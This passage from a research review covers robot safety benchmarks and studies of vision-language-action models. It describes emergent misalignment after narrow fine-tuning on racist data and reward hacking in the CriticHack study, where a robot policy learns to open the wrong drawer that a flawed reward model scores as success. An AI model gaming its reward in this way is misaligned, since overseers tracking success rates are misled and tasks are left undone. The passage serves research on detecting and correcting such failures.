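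The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes how the benchmark's developers used injury reports to cover rare accidents. The first part consists of text questions. In one, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity, and say whether alerting the grandmother would reduce the risk. The second part gives the model images and physical limits. For example, a robot that can carry 10 kilograms per arm has to point to the items it may lift. The third part uses generated videos and asks for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

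Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that its newer reasoning model is better than the previous one at recognizing risks, judging the effects of actions, and deciding when to intervene. That model plans tasks and sends instructions to a separate action model, which moves the robot. These results, from the ASIMOV safety benchmark, cover only the planner. A planner with good judgment could stop the robot from starting a dangerous task, but the action model could still knock over a glass while carrying out a harmless instruction.

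*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) comes closer to testing both in one model. It uses about 1,500 videos in which a hazard leads to visible harm, and measures how much the internal activity of several vision-language-action models (VLAs) differs from their activity during calm frames. In all six settings, the response in the vision and language parts grew as the harm approached, and was strongest when the harm began. The parts that generate actions responded less.

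This suggests that information about harm reaches the model but has little effect on what it does. However, accidents also involve sudden movement, and controlling for motion and changes in appearance reduced the vision and language response near the harm to about a third. The remaining response could reflect something about the videos other than danger. The models were watching recorded accidents, so the study can't show whether a robot would prevent an accident it was about to cause.

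*HazardArena* (2026) tests actions directly, using pairs of similar scenes where the same movements are safe in one and dangerous in the other. A pair might involve pouring water into a cup and onto a power strip. When researchers fine-tuned several VLAs on safe tasks only, the models got better at those tasks but also carried out more of the dangerous ones. The same happened on a physical robot arm.

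This could have happened without the robots becoming more reckless. A clumsy robot may fail to pour water anywhere, and practice with cups also makes it better at pouring it onto a power strip. The skill carried over to the dangerous scene, but the training hadn't taught the robot to refrain from pouring there. Adding examples of refusal to the training helped only partly, because the robots learned superficial patterns. A separate vision-language model that checked for danger also missed some dangers.

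### Narrow habits in models that act

Emergent misalignment in language models suggests that a narrow habit can change conduct on unrelated tasks. No published experiment appears to have tested this in an action model, for example by training a robot to handle tools roughly and then checking how it treats food or people. SafeVLA's tests mostly cover the same kinds of accident as its training, so they don't answer this question.

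The closest available experiment used a vision-language model that answers in text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples from a set of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They then asked it general questions, 250 about ordinary pictures and 150 in text alone. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

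The average score rose from about 1 to 71 on questions about pictures and reached 41 on text questions. With a much smaller adapter, the picture score was still 39 but the text score stayed near 1, so a text-only test would have missed the change. Mixing in 90 percent harmless examples also gave a picture score of 39. The two scores of 39 and their margins of error match to the second decimal, so one may be a copying error. Further training on harmless examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

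The spread to text questions is stronger evidence of a broad change than the spread to ordinary pictures. Ordinary pictures often contain people, and some of the harmful answers to them were stereotypes like those the model had learned from the faces. In those cases, the model may have been applying what it had learned to similar images. Rating the worst of three answers also raises the scores, although Gulati and Raval found the same trends with averages.

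Many VLAs start from models like Gemma, so a harmful disposition could be present before a robot learns to act. But robot training can erase much of a model's ability to answer questions, and nobody has shown whether such a disposition would survive that training or affect the robot's movements. The comparison between agents and language models therefore lacks its most direct evidence. This gap doesn't count for or against imitation pretraining, because researchers could have run the experiment on existing robot models but apparently haven't. The experiment would need to control for surface features such as speed of movement, since answer length strongly affected the results in *An Emergent Mirage*.

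### A reward that also favors the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on flawed rewards. The researchers started with a robot policy that had learned by supervised training to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They then trained it on scores from Robometer, a model that uses eight frames from an attempt to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. They used the simulator's own records to check which drawer the robot had opened.

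The original policy opened the right drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on different rewards.

| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Actual task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

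An engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought Robometer was working. The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8 percent before training, 24 percent after training with Robometer and 10 percent after training on actual completion.

Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to spot. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

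The reweighting formula for a clone with a KL penalty explains why both outcomes increased. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer in 17 percent of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14 percent and otherwise achieves little. If those outcomes score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, then at $\beta=0.25$ the optimal policy opens the right drawer 40 percent of the time and the wrong one 27 percent. Both replace attempts that achieved little. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements in a stacking task would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20 to 69 percent in the arrangement they had picked and in neither of the others.

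To fix this, they redrew each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then scored the redrawn frames with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. This method needs no human labels but depends on being able to redraw the scene.

The starting policy did little to limit the exploitation. Policies that learned to open the wrong drawer more often had about the same KL divergence from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't have this effect. Opening the wrong drawer was already one of the starting policy's common mistakes, so the robot could do it more often without changing its behavior much.

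A stronger KL penalty could help preserve the mistake. In the example with invented scores, weakening the penalty by reducing $\beta$ to 0.02 gives the right drawer a probability of 94 percent and the wrong one 6 percent, because the small difference in score matters more. A weaker penalty helps only if the reward model scores successes higher than wrong drawers. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with a second starting policy, which had already received some reward training, Robometer tended to do the opposite. A weaker penalty in that case would push the robot further toward the wrong drawer.
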